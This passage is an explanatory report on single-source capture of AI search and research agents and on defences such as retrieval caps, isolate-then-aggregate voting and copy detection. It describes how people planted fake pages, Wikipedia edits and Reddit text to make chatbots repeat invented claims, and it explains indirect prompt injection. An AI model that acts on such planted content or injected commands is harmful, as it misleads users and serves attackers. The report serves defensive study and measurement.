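# Source diversity requirements as a defence against single-source capture of an AI agent's beliefs

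## What single-source capture is and what a diversity rule is meant to prevent

Single-source capture occurs when changing what one source publishes is enough to change what an AI agent believes. An agent here is a language model that searches, reads and uses tools over several steps to answer a question or carry out a task, and its beliefs are the claims it asserts or acts on. A source diversity requirement is meant to prevent capture by limiting how much of the agent's evidence may come from any one source, or by requiring the agent to find separate support for a claim before relying on it. Such a rule can work without anyone knowing in advance which source is lying, but it also makes the agent miss some true answers, because many true claims have only one source.

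In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort capture can take. He spent 20 minutes writing an entirely made-up article for his personal website, "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that does not exist, put himself first, and filled the lower places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. According to his account, reprinted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were all repeating the ranking less than a day later. Anthropic's Claude was not, though Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Claude may just have been slower to pick up the page. Some answers said the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire,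 and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

The chatbots found the article on the live web and had not trained on it, despite the title of Schneier's post. Landymore explained in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that the trick works on questions whose answers are missing from the training data, because the chatbot then searches the web. Gizmodo noticed that Google's record of search interest in the subject was a flat line, and a single page can easily dominate a subject that nobody looks up. No other page addressed the question, so a chatbot that faithfully summarised the available evidence was summarising only Germain's article.

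Publicity seems to have corrected that answer. When Gizmodo tried it, Google reported no prominent journalists known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT, after some prompting, traced the story to one misleading or humorous source. But Google still repeated Germain's other invention, an article about traffic police who hula-hoop. During the podcast interview in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host typed the question into Google and got back the fictional officers, with details of their technique.

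Companies have more to gain from this than journalists do. Germain mentioned an unnamed study in which about 44 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post where a company had ranked itself first. Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI responses as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates this clarification to 15 May 2026 and describes it as adding no new rules. But Google has to catch a spammer before it can act, whereas a diversity rule limits any one party's influence on an answer, whether or not that party is honest.

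### How a document becomes a belief

The agent first sends a query to a search engine and receives a ranked list of results. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), a method for training research agents to plan better, the list has ten entries, each with a title, a web address and a snippet. The agent chooses which addresses to open. A browsing tool then reads the first segment of each page, summarises what is relevant to the question, stores the summary in short-term memory, and either reads on or stops. The step that selects documents or passages and gives them to the model is usually called retrieval, and answering from them is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

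Bigger systems divide the work among several agents. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an orchestrator plans the search tasks, reader agents extract information from the documents, an aggregator merges the extracts for each task into a short report, and a writer combines these into a long report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes research agents that also store sources, interim findings and earlier searches, and draw on them when they write. A false claim that enters such a store early reaches the writer as a finding, several summaries removed from the page it came from.

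*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two failures, fetching a bad page and believing it. Most systems let the model decide what to believe, and it relies on implicit signs: how authoritative and recent a source looks, and how well it agrees with other sources. Agreement matters most for single-source capture, because one party can manufacture it. What the agent has read also shapes what it searches for next, so an early capture can steer the search towards more of the same material.

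### One origin behind several outlets

Counting sources is harder than it sounds. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes how he got several leading chatbots to name him world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a real card game that, as far as he knows, has no world championship. He registered 6nimmt.com for about $12, posted a press release there about his victory in Munich, and added a paragraph to Wikipedia's article on the game that cited his site. Anyone checking the claim would have found it on both sites, but Stoner had put it on both.

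The two sites are separate *outlets*, the sites, accounts or publications where documents appear. Both documents have the same *origin*, the person, body or act of information-gathering that a claim comes from, which here is Stoner. His Wikipedia paragraph is a *copy*, a document that repeats another's information, whether word for word, edited or rewritten. Both texts are also *planted passages*, text that an attacker has placed where the agent will retrieve it.

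Whether an agent is captured depends on where its sources got their information. If Stoner had named a different winner, both pages would have changed, and so would the chatbots' answer. If a games magazine had sent its own reporter to a real final, its report would have stayed the same whatever Stoner decided. A captured agent's belief can still be true. For example, an agent that takes a company's registered address only from the official register is captured by the register, usually without harm. Capture does not require malice either. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue in pizza sauce based on an eleven-year-old Reddit joke.

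### Sole source, crowding and copying

Sometimes one origin dominates because nobody else has written on the question. Search engine researchers call this gap a data void. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 audit, tested whether data voids explain why chatbots cite the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that spread Kremlin claims. The audit collected 416 answers from ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 to 13 questions based on known false claims, asked repeatedly from two countries. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported the false claim. The network was cited in 34 answers, nearly all of them to narrow questions about details absent from mainstream coverage.

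Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives a far higher figure. Her employer NewsGuard, which sells data on false claims to AI developers, found that leading chatbots repeated Pravda claims a third of the time. The auditors objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had relied on obscure ones, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with those that repeated it. Both teams started from known falsehoods and tested chatbots from early 2025, so their percentages give little indication of ordinary use today. In both accounts, though, chatbots did well on events that many outlets had covered and worse where coverage was thin. Thin coverage can mislead experienced people too. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, was finishing a story for ProPublica when Google's AI answers, drawing on a company's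 fictional website, made him think he had missed something major.

Crowding happens when other evidence exists but one origin supplies many of the retrieved results. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as an injured receiver for the San Francisco 49ers and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. He kept up the story on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, so the claim appeared on three platforms but came from one man. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. Search engines and AI occasionally confirmed that he played for the team, according to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026). The only evidence against him in the team's roster was the absence of his name, which is hard to retrieve. Even a single page can cause crowding over a long research session, since Zhang and colleagues found that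 deep-research agents keep returning to the same few user-edited pages on a topic.

Copying spreads a claim to outlets that look unconnected. Sadeghi reports that the Pravda sites produce nothing original and instead republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, at tens of thousands of articles a week. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other propaganda outlets instead. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells its own remedy, but the finding is also what one would expect if the network only republishes material from elsewhere.

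Sources that repeat a false claim can be honest. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace Germain with an article about a later contest that she had won, but failed. In the Scientific American interview, Germain guessed that his BBC report and a few blog posts had given his claim extra weight with search engines, although the report repeated the claim only to call it false.

These routes overlap. In early 2024 a team under Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. These four documents were the only literature on the disease. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating it as real, sometimes in answer to users who had asked about discoloured eyelids without naming the disease. Other scientists then cited the preprints,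 even though at least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up," according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

### False content and hidden instructions

A document can also subvert an agent with a command, as in indirect prompt injection, where an attacker puts text on a web page instructing the model to drop its task and, say, transfer bitcoin to a given wallet. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) distinguishes this from cases where the page contains only a claim. He compares two notices from a seller of £100 airline tickets. One instructs the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and the other promises a 90 per cent refund after three days. A filter trained to spot instructions can catch the first. The refund promise reads like any other offer, and checking whether it is true requires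 information from outside the page.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 scenarios in which a search returned one such document and the agent had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models included it in 62 to 98 per cent of cases. When a fact-check appeared beside it, the range fell to 3 to 77 per cent, and when a warning about the source was added as well, no model included it in more than 32 per cent of cases. Those models date from 2025, but newer evidence is consistent with these results. Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 research sessions in a sandbox and found that prompt injection had almost no effect. However, an attack that gave no instructions and only introduced a made-up measure for comparing the options put the attacker's choice at the top of 16 to 28 per cent of reports.

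A false claim becomes more persuasive as it makes up more of an agent's evidence, so a diversity rule can weaken it by limiting how much evidence one source supplies. This limit does not reliably stop injected commands, because a command can work after the agent reads it once, in a single passage that the limit allows. Some designs do confine a command to the group of passages it arrived in, but that is a side benefit, and the agent still needs separate defences against injection.

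### Three forms of the rule

A *cap* at retrieval sets the largest number or share of passages that one origin may supply. Suppose an agent reads ten passages, four of them from one origin, and the cap is two. The system replaces two of the four with the next-ranked passages from other origins, and the first origin's share falls from 40 to 20 per cent.

A limit on influence applies later, when the agent combines what it has read. In *isolate-then-aggregate*, the model answers separately from each group of passages, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote merges the answers. If all of an origin's passages are in one of five groups, that origin controls only one of the five votes, however persuasive its text.

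*Independent confirmation* restricts the agent's output. The agent may assert a claim or act on it only if at least two sources that gathered their information separately support it, much as newsrooms ask for a second source.

The ideas behind source diversity rules are older than language models. Fault-tolerant computing has designs that reach the right result even when some components fail or give false outputs, and ensemble methods in machine learning combine the votes of many models. Search engineers have long kept near-identical results from filling a page, and journalists have long argued over when two sources should count as one.

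The three forms block different routes:

| | Cap at retrieval | Limit on influence | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sole source** | No: a lone page fits under a cap on numbers | No: there is nothing to outvote it | Yes |
| **Crowding** | Yes | Yes, if the origin reaches only a minority of groups | Yes: many passages from one origin count once |
| **Copying** | Only if the cap counts origins, not outlets | Only if the copies share a group or stay in the minority | Only if the agent can tell a copy from separate reporting |

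Stoner's championship would pass a confirmation rule that counted web addresses, because Wikipedia would count as the second source. Confirmation is the only form of diversity rule that would help against Germain's article. An agent under that rule would have had to say that it found the ranking of technology journalists by hot dogs eaten on one personal website and nowhere else.

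## Measuring how much an agent relies on a few sources

The simplest way to measure an agent's reliance on a source is to calculate the share of the agent's evidence that the source supplied. Suppose an agent retrieves ten passages to answer a question, five from source A, two from B, and one each from C, D and E. A has the largest share, at 50 per cent. A cap on reliance limits this largest share, but the figure doesn't show how the rest of the evidence is divided. A's share would still be 50 per cent if the other five passages all came from B.

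The *effective number of sources* takes every share into account. It is how many equal, independent sources would be worth as much as the unequal or overlapping ones at hand. To find it, square each origin's share, add the squares, and divide one by the total:

0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.32, and 1 / 0.32 ≈ 3.1

The five origins are therefore about as diverse as three equal ones. The 0.32 is the chance that two passages drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, have the same origin. Economists call this sum of squared shares the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Squaring gives more weight to larger shares, and A alone contributes 0.25 of the 0.32. As long as A supplies half the passages, the effective number stays below four, however many small origins share the other half.

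Audits of AI search more often report the *Gini index*, which comes from the study of income inequality. It is 0 when every source supplies the same amount and approaches 1 when one of many sources supplies nearly everything. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, gives the formula as

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

where U is the number of sources, xᵢ is how many times source i appears, and x̄ is the average number of appearances. In the example, the differences between origins add up to 36 when each pair is counted in both directions. There are five origins with an average of two passages each, so G is 36 / (2 × 25 × 2), or 0.36.

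The Gini index can mislead anyone who is worried about capture, because it compares only the sources that appear and takes no account of how few they are:

| Where the ten passages come from | Largest share | Effective number | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five origins: 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 3.1 | 0.36 |
| Two origins: 5, 5 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| One origin: 10 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Ten origins: 1 each | 10% | 10 | 0 |

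An agent that read only A would get the same perfect score as one that read ten separate origins. The largest share and the effective number are safer guides for a single answer, but both depend on identifying the origins correctly. If B had copied A, A's real share would be 70 per cent and the effective number would be 1.9.

### Changing one origin and asking again

A source's share of what an agent read may not match its influence on what the agent concluded. In December 2025, hours before Jake Paul was due to box Anthony Joshua, Google's AI Overview named Paul as the winner. The overview cited several sources, so anyone counting them would have thought the answer well supported. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of them said Paul had won, and it was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative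 Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of cited sources contributed nothing to the text of the answer.

The definition of capture suggests a more direct test, which is to change the content from one origin, run the agent again, and see whether its answer changes. In the ten-passage example, a tester would rewrite A's five passages to support a different answer, leave the other five alone, and repeat the question. The tester would then do the same for each of B, C, D and E, because the boxing answer shows that an answer can depend on a small source.

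Removing an origin's passages is easier than rewriting them, but it can miss capture. If all five origins give the same answer, that answer will probably survive the loss of A. The agent might still follow A over the other four if A's passages gave a different answer, and only rewriting would reveal this. Removal works best when A is the only origin that addresses the question, because the agent has nothing left to answer from. The tester also has to decide whether to leave the five places empty, which isolates A's influence on the model, or fill them with the next search results, which shows what the agent would have believed if A had never published.

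Either version needs repeated runs, because AI search engines can change their answers even when the question stays the same. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked five systems yes-or-no questions and repeated them five minutes later. Between 9 and 27 per cent of the answers switched between yes, no and mixed, even with the models' randomness set to zero where the system allowed it. For example, AI Overviews first answered no and then yes when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre.

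If an agent's answer changes by chance in 15 per cent of reruns, a tester who alters each of five origins once has a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of seeing at least one such change. Testers can account for this by running the original and altered versions many times each and comparing how often each answer appears.

Comparing lists of citations is no substitute, because citations can vary even more than the answers. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) found that when a commercial research agent received the same prompt ten times, a typical pair of its reports shared only about 1 per cent of the pages cited in either. Citations vary less in simpler products. Grossman and colleagues put the average overlap between two simultaneous runs of AI Overviews at 66 per cent, against 78 per cent for ordinary Google results.

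A tester with access to a model's internals can avoid some of the reruns. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates which words in the retrieved passages most influence the model, and raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across several passages. The method takes about a second per question on some small models. But it can mistake agreement between honest sources for planted agreement. In a test on passages that supported the correct answer, it raised a false alarm 39 per cent of the time.

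### What one altered page can do

Zhang and colleagues ran the alteration test on three open research agents (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink), using 176 questions grouped into 11 clusters on similar topics. The topics included cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food near Austin. The team chose topics where people value other users' advice and someone could profit from manipulating it, so the results probably overstate the problem for web searches in general. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

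Pages from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17 to 23 per cent of what the agents retrieved and 17 to 19 per cent of what they cited. Reddit alone supplied more than half of the user-written pages retrieved. These shares are moderate, but the agents retrieved some of the same pages for different questions. In at least 10 of the 11 clusters, each agent retrieved at least one user-written page for two or more questions. STORM retrieved one page for 16 questions, and OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11. Someone who edits such a page therefore does not need to guess how a user will phrase a question.

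The team then picked the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often in each cluster and added a sentence promoting an invented business or product. They changed only the copy on its way to the agent and left the live web alone. They recorded whether the agent received the altered page, whether its report cited the page, and whether the report mentioned the invented name:

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
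|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report cited the page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report mentioned the invented name | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report mentioned the name, counting only runs that received the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The paper's detailed results show that the last row is the rate of mentions among runs that received the planted text, although the abstract presents it as the share of reports that cited the text. Over all runs, one altered page put the invented name in a fifth to two-fifths of reports. Altering three pages per cluster raised this to between a third and just under a half, mainly because the agents were more likely to come across at least one of them.

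Random variation cannot explain these mentions of the invented business. No report named it unless the agent had received an altered page, as expected, since the name appeared only on those pages. Testers can also use invented names, because the baseline is then zero and they can avoid many of the repeated runs that a yes-or-no question needs.

In those runs the agents saw only the short snippets that accompany search results, where one extra sentence is conspicuous. The team therefore repeated the test with full Reddit threads, this time altering three pages per cluster. The planted text made up at most about 4 per cent of what the agent retrieved, and only about 0.5 per cent for STORM. Even so, the invented name appeared in 30 to 53 per cent of the reports from runs that received the planted text, or 18 to 31 per cent of all runs.

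This result is a problem for any rule based on shares. A Reddit thread is one outlet with many origins, and the attacker was one of those origins and wrote only a tiny share of the text. No plausible cap on an origin's share would have excluded the attacker, and the effective number of sources would barely have changed.

But getting a name into a report is easier than overturning an answer. In the team's restaurant example, the altered report still recommended real restaurants and added an invented one, and any single source can add an item to a list. A better test of capture would use a question with one right answer and several honest sources that give it.

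How often invented items appeared in reports also depended on the subject. In runs that received the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, depending on the agent, compared with 0 to 30 per cent for an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. In another test on 460 more varied questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM received the altered content in 22 per cent of runs and named a non-existent compound in 10 per cent.

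Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web. They could only count the agents' citations. On the same 176 questions, 12.1 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157) went to user-written pages, against 0.4 per cent (3 of 748) for OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini cited one YouTube video 19 times, about cancelling an Xfinity subscription.

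The gap suggests that Gemini is more exposed to pages that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agent may still read such pages without citing them, as it cited only about four pages per report, compared with Gemini's 29. A low share of user-written pages also doesn't mean a wide range of sources, since an agent could avoid Reddit and still take everything from one company's website.

### Why audits of AI search disagree

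Most other evidence comes from audits that ask AI search engines many questions and count the websites they cite. Two of these audits give Gini coefficients for overlapping sets of engines. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) uses 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and *Don't Measure Once* (2026) uses questions about brands.

| Gini index of cited websites | Politics, health and environment | Brands |
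|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Copilot | 0.49 | not tested |
| Google AI Mode | not tested | 0.78 |

ChatGPT's citations are more concentrated than Gemini's in the first audit but less concentrated in the second, so neither ranking should be treated as fixed. The index also rises with the number of questions. After one question, most cited websites have appeared once, so the index is close to 0. After hundreds, Wikipedia has many citations while most sites still have one, so the index is high.

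The Gini index can be high even when no single website dominates. For the four engines together, Allaham and Diakopoulos report an index of 0.68, but their figures imply that Wikipedia, the most cited site, received less than 4 per cent of all citations. The index was high because 59 per cent of the websites appeared only once.

Some Chinese AI products rely heavily on one site. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that Baidu's chatbot Wenxin took 20 per cent of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, whereas ChatGPT's most cited site supplied 3.2 per cent. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that, in Chinese, the largest site's share was 27.1 per cent for Baidu's AI search and 6.6 per cent for Google's, so the language of the questions cannot fully explain this reliance. However, Baijiahao publishes work by many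 writers, so Wenxin's citations to it may not all come from the same origin.

Audits that compare AI search with ordinary search seem to disagree about which draws on a wider range of sources. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI engines and found an average of 3.4 websites per answer, against 7.3 on a page of results from Google or Bing. Yet over all the queries, every AI engine had a lower Gini index than Google and Bing, which indicates a more even spread of sources, although only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both. Kirsten and colleagues also found wide sourcing, with 53 per cent of the websites behind AI Overviews missing from Google's first ten results for the same query.

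The contradiction mostly disappears when we separate concentration within one answer from concentration across many answers. Suppose two engines each answer 100 questions. The first cites the same ten outlets every time, while the second cites just one outlet per answer, a different one each time. Within an answer, the effective number is ten for the first engine and one for the second. Across all 100 answers, it is still ten for the first but 100 for the second. Both have a Gini index of 0. An attacker who controls one outlet supplies a tenth of the evidence for every answer from the first engine, or all of the evidence for a single answer from the second.

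The AI engines that Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested behaved somewhat like the second engine, with few websites per answer but a wide spread overall. Ordinary Google news results can behave more like the first. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), a study of news searches in Brazil, the UK and the US, gives an average sum of squared shares of 0.09 for a single query, equivalent to about 11 equal outlets. The average Gini index for a single query was only 0.32. Across all queries the Gini index rose to 0.82, because the same outlets kept reappearing and 2.1 per cent of them supplied half the results. The effective number of outlets was still about 200, so no single outlet came close to dominating the results.

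*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much answers repeat the same news outlets. For pairs of answers, it calculates the chance that an outlet picked at random from one matches an outlet picked from the other. The effective number of outlets is 1 divided by the average of these chances. For questions in English about events within one Latin American country, this number was lower for all four language models than for the search engines. For questions in the local language, the results were mixed, and Grok's number was higher than the search engines'. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results may not hold for current products. The results also do not show how many outlets supported any particular answer.

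Product design explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) reports that in June 2026 ChatGPT cited an average of 17.8 pages per question and Copilot 4.5. Grossman and colleagues found similar numbers of sources for AI Overviews (9.2), Gemini (9.7) and ordinary Google results (8.8). A product that displays more links will usually look more diverse, whether or not the extra pages influenced the answer.

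A rule that limits sources within an answer requires two figures for each answer, the largest share and the effective number. In the news searches studied in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, the average query drew on the equivalent of about 11 equal outlets. The ten-passage example has an effective number of 3.1, so it is far more concentrated than an ordinary page of Google news results, although the study counted outlets rather than origins.

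Counting how often an agent relies on each page across many answers shows which pages would give an attacker the most influence, and so which ones the agent's developer should check first.

All these audits count websites, but a website can be defined in more than one way. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) analyses the same 131,514 citations using two definitions. Four-fifths of the citations come from 18 per cent of sites if all the subdomains of a site count together, and from 21 per cent if each subdomain counts separately. Grouping websites that took their information from the same origin could change the figures far more, but none of these audits attempted it.

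## Deciding which documents count as one source

The choice of unit can change the result of every diversity rule. Suppose an agent wants to know what started a factory fire and retrieves ten passages from ten pages. Four are the same news agency story on four newspapers' websites. One is from a fifth newspaper, which sent its own reporter. Two are Reddit posts by different workers who saw the fire. The other three are the factory's press release, a trade site's rewrite of that release, and a statement from the fire service. One company owns the fifth newspaper and two of the four that ran the agency story.

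| Unit | Number of sources | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Domain | 9 | 20% | 8.3 |
| Owner | 7 | 30% | 5.6 |
| Author | 7 | 40% | 4.5 |
| Origin | 6 | 40% | 4.2 |

With a cap of two passages per source, an agent that counts domains keeps all ten. An agent that counts origins drops two of the agency copies. One that counts owners has to drop a passage from the newspaper company, possibly the only newspaper report that did not come from the agency. Other forms of the rule also depend on how the agent counts sources. If only the agency blames arson, an agent that requires confirmation and counts domains will count four sources for arson when there is only one.

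### What each unit misses

Counting pages stops an agent from using the same page twice and does little else.

Counting by author comes closer to what matters, but many pages name no author, and one person can write under several accounts. The author row in the table assumes that all four newspapers kept the agency reporter's byline. If they dropped it, the four copies might count as four sources. An honest author may also have gathered no information of their own, like the trade writer who rewrote the press release.

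Counting each domain as one source is popular because a program can read the domain straight from the web address. This works badly for sites where anyone can publish. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* reports tests of 22 publishing platforms connected to domains that AI search engines cite heavily or widely. At 15 of them, the barriers to opening an account and posting were low or medium, and 18 published new posts within minutes or with no visible review. A per-domain cap treats thousands of unrelated people on one such platform as a single source, and it treats one person who posts on five platforms as five sources.

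Grouping documents by owner works for newspaper chains and for networks like the one described in *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025), where four outlets aimed at different US states used identical article templates. It fails when rival companies buy the same news agency story, and it wrongly merges two newsrooms that share an owner but did their own reporting.

The unit that fits the definition of capture is the act of gathering information, such as an interview, a measurement or a search of court records, but it is also the hardest to see. Even news agencies often take their stories from elsewhere. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 articles the agency had received from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. It reports that 52 per cent of the Slovenian articles reused foreign sentences,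 although the 387 matched articles it lists would make it 37 per cent. On either figure, an agent that treated the Slovenian agency as an independent check on the foreign ones would often be wrong. Only 4.4 per cent of the matches paired one sentence with another, while the rest split, merged or summarised the original.

An article can also have several origins. The fifth newspaper's reporter may have interviewed the fire chief about the cause and taken the number of injured from the agency. Her article would then be independent evidence about the cause, but would only repeat the agency's number of injured. An agent should therefore group documents separately for each relevant claim, even though this takes more work than labelling each document once.

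### Finding copies by their wording

Most copy detectors compare wording by cutting each text into overlapping word sequences, often of five words. "The fire broke out shortly after midnight on Tuesday" contains five such sequences, starting with "The fire broke out shortly". If another newspaper changes Tuesday to Monday, four of the five stay the same, and the two sentences contain six different sequences between them. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by this total, 4/6 or 0.67. "Flames took hold just past midnight on Tuesday" means the same as the original but shares no five-word sequence with it, so it scores 0.

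An agent with ten passages has only 45 pairs to compare. A developer who wants to group a whole document store in advance has far more, since 200,000 articles make about 20 billion pairs. MinHash, a technique from 1997, makes this manageable by giving each text a short fingerprint:

1. A hash function turns every word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The detector keeps only the smallest number from each text.
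2. Two texts have the same smallest number when the lowest-numbered sequence in either text appears in both. The chance of this equals their Jaccard similarity.
3. The detector repeats the process with, say, 64 different hash functions. The share of the 64 numbers that match is an estimate of the similarity, typically within about 0.06 when the true value is 0.6.
4. It sorts the texts by parts of their fingerprints, so that it compares only texts that already agree on some part.
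5. It links every pair above a threshold and joins the links into chains. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one chain.

The last step can go wrong because one false link can merge two large, unrelated groups. *A Massive Scale Semantic Similarity Dataset of Historical English* (2023), which groups reprinted articles in old newspapers, reduces this risk by looking for tightly connected clusters within the network of links. It also discards any group of more than 50 articles that spans more than five dates.

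*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that some language models treat reprints as confirmation, then used this kind of detector to measure how common copying is in the news. Using a threshold of 0.6, the detector compared the first 2,000 characters of each of 200,000 randomly sampled English articles, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. It linked 18.9 per cent of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The real share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the full collection and so left out the matching copies of many articles. Most of the 12,243 chains of copies involved two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten.

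The researchers then labelled 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Newspapers with one owner sharing an article | 40 |
| Syndication, such as licensed columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Aggregator republishing another outlet | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts. They agreed every time on whether both articles came from one source, though not always on what kind. Grouping articles by newspaper owner would have caught 40 of the 123 real copies, or somewhat more, because newspapers with the same owner sometimes also carry the same agency story.

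All 27 false matches came from repeated page text such as login and paywall notices. Deleting every line that appeared in at least 20 articles reduced the false matches to three, but also removed seven real ones. Removing repeated lines should be the first step in building a detector.

Chaining caused little trouble here because, in chains of three or more articles, 98 per cent of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one.

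To see what the detector missed, Metales and colleagues made altered copies of 200 articles. When they cut the agency credit, the first line and the last 30 per cent of the text, the detector caught 92 per cent of the copies. They also had three language models reword the articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The detector caught none of these 600 versions.

If a detector has a 92 per cent chance of catching each edited copy of a document, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. A single missed copy would count as a separate source from the original, which is enough to satisfy a rule that requires two sources.

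### Copies in new words

An obvious remedy is to compare meaning with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Models trained to recognise reprints help with damaged copies. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) tested them on 27,210 historical newswire articles, and they clearly beat methods that compare word sequences. *RETSim* (2023) reports a similar advantage on the same articles, where MinHash scored between 0.74 and 0.78, with 1 being a perfect grouping.

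But two reporters who cover the same fire separately will also write articles that mean nearly the same thing. Metales and colleagues used embedding models to compare articles with an original report. Typical similarity was 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports of the same event and 0.89 to 0.98 for machine rewrites, depending on the model. A threshold high enough to keep independent reports separate would miss many of the rewrites.

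Their alternative is to ask whether the later report adds any names or figures. A program extracts the people, places, organisations, dates, quantities and quotations from both reports, and calculates

novelty = items in the later report that the earlier one lacks / all items in the later report

A rewrite with ten such items, two of them new, has a novelty of 0.2. An article whose reporter found her own witness and damage estimate might score 0.6. Anything below 0.4 counts as a copy.

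| Later report | Typical novelty | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rewrite | 0.21 | 91% |
| Machine rewrite with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
| Journalist's version of the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The test works well on machine rewrites but badly on articles in which journalists have added some names and figures of their own to a press release or agency story, as they usually do. It detected only 11 of 63 such articles. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30 per cent of them but would also flag 5 per cent of the independent reports.

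The researchers had chosen those 63 articles from pairs with a word similarity below 0.2, so the wording detector would have missed all of them at its usual threshold of 0.6. Word similarity was still a better guide than names. Given one journalist's derivative and one independent report, the derivative had the higher word similarity about 90 per cent of the time, because some derivatives keep a few long passages. The tests based on names ranked the two correctly only 61 to 63 per cent of the time. A long shared passage therefore deserves a closer look, even when the overall similarity is far too low to count as a match.

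The novelty test also doesn't account for what a report says about the names in it, so an article in which a minister denies a story can look like a copy of one in which she confirms it.

The test's misses tend to cluster, which helps the defender. Metales and colleagues had one model rewrite 20 articles ten times each. The test missed 6 per cent of the copies, all of them from three articles. If the misses had fallen at random, about nine articles would have had at least one missed copy. When the model added invented details, the test missed at least one copy of ten articles.

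### Shared mistakes

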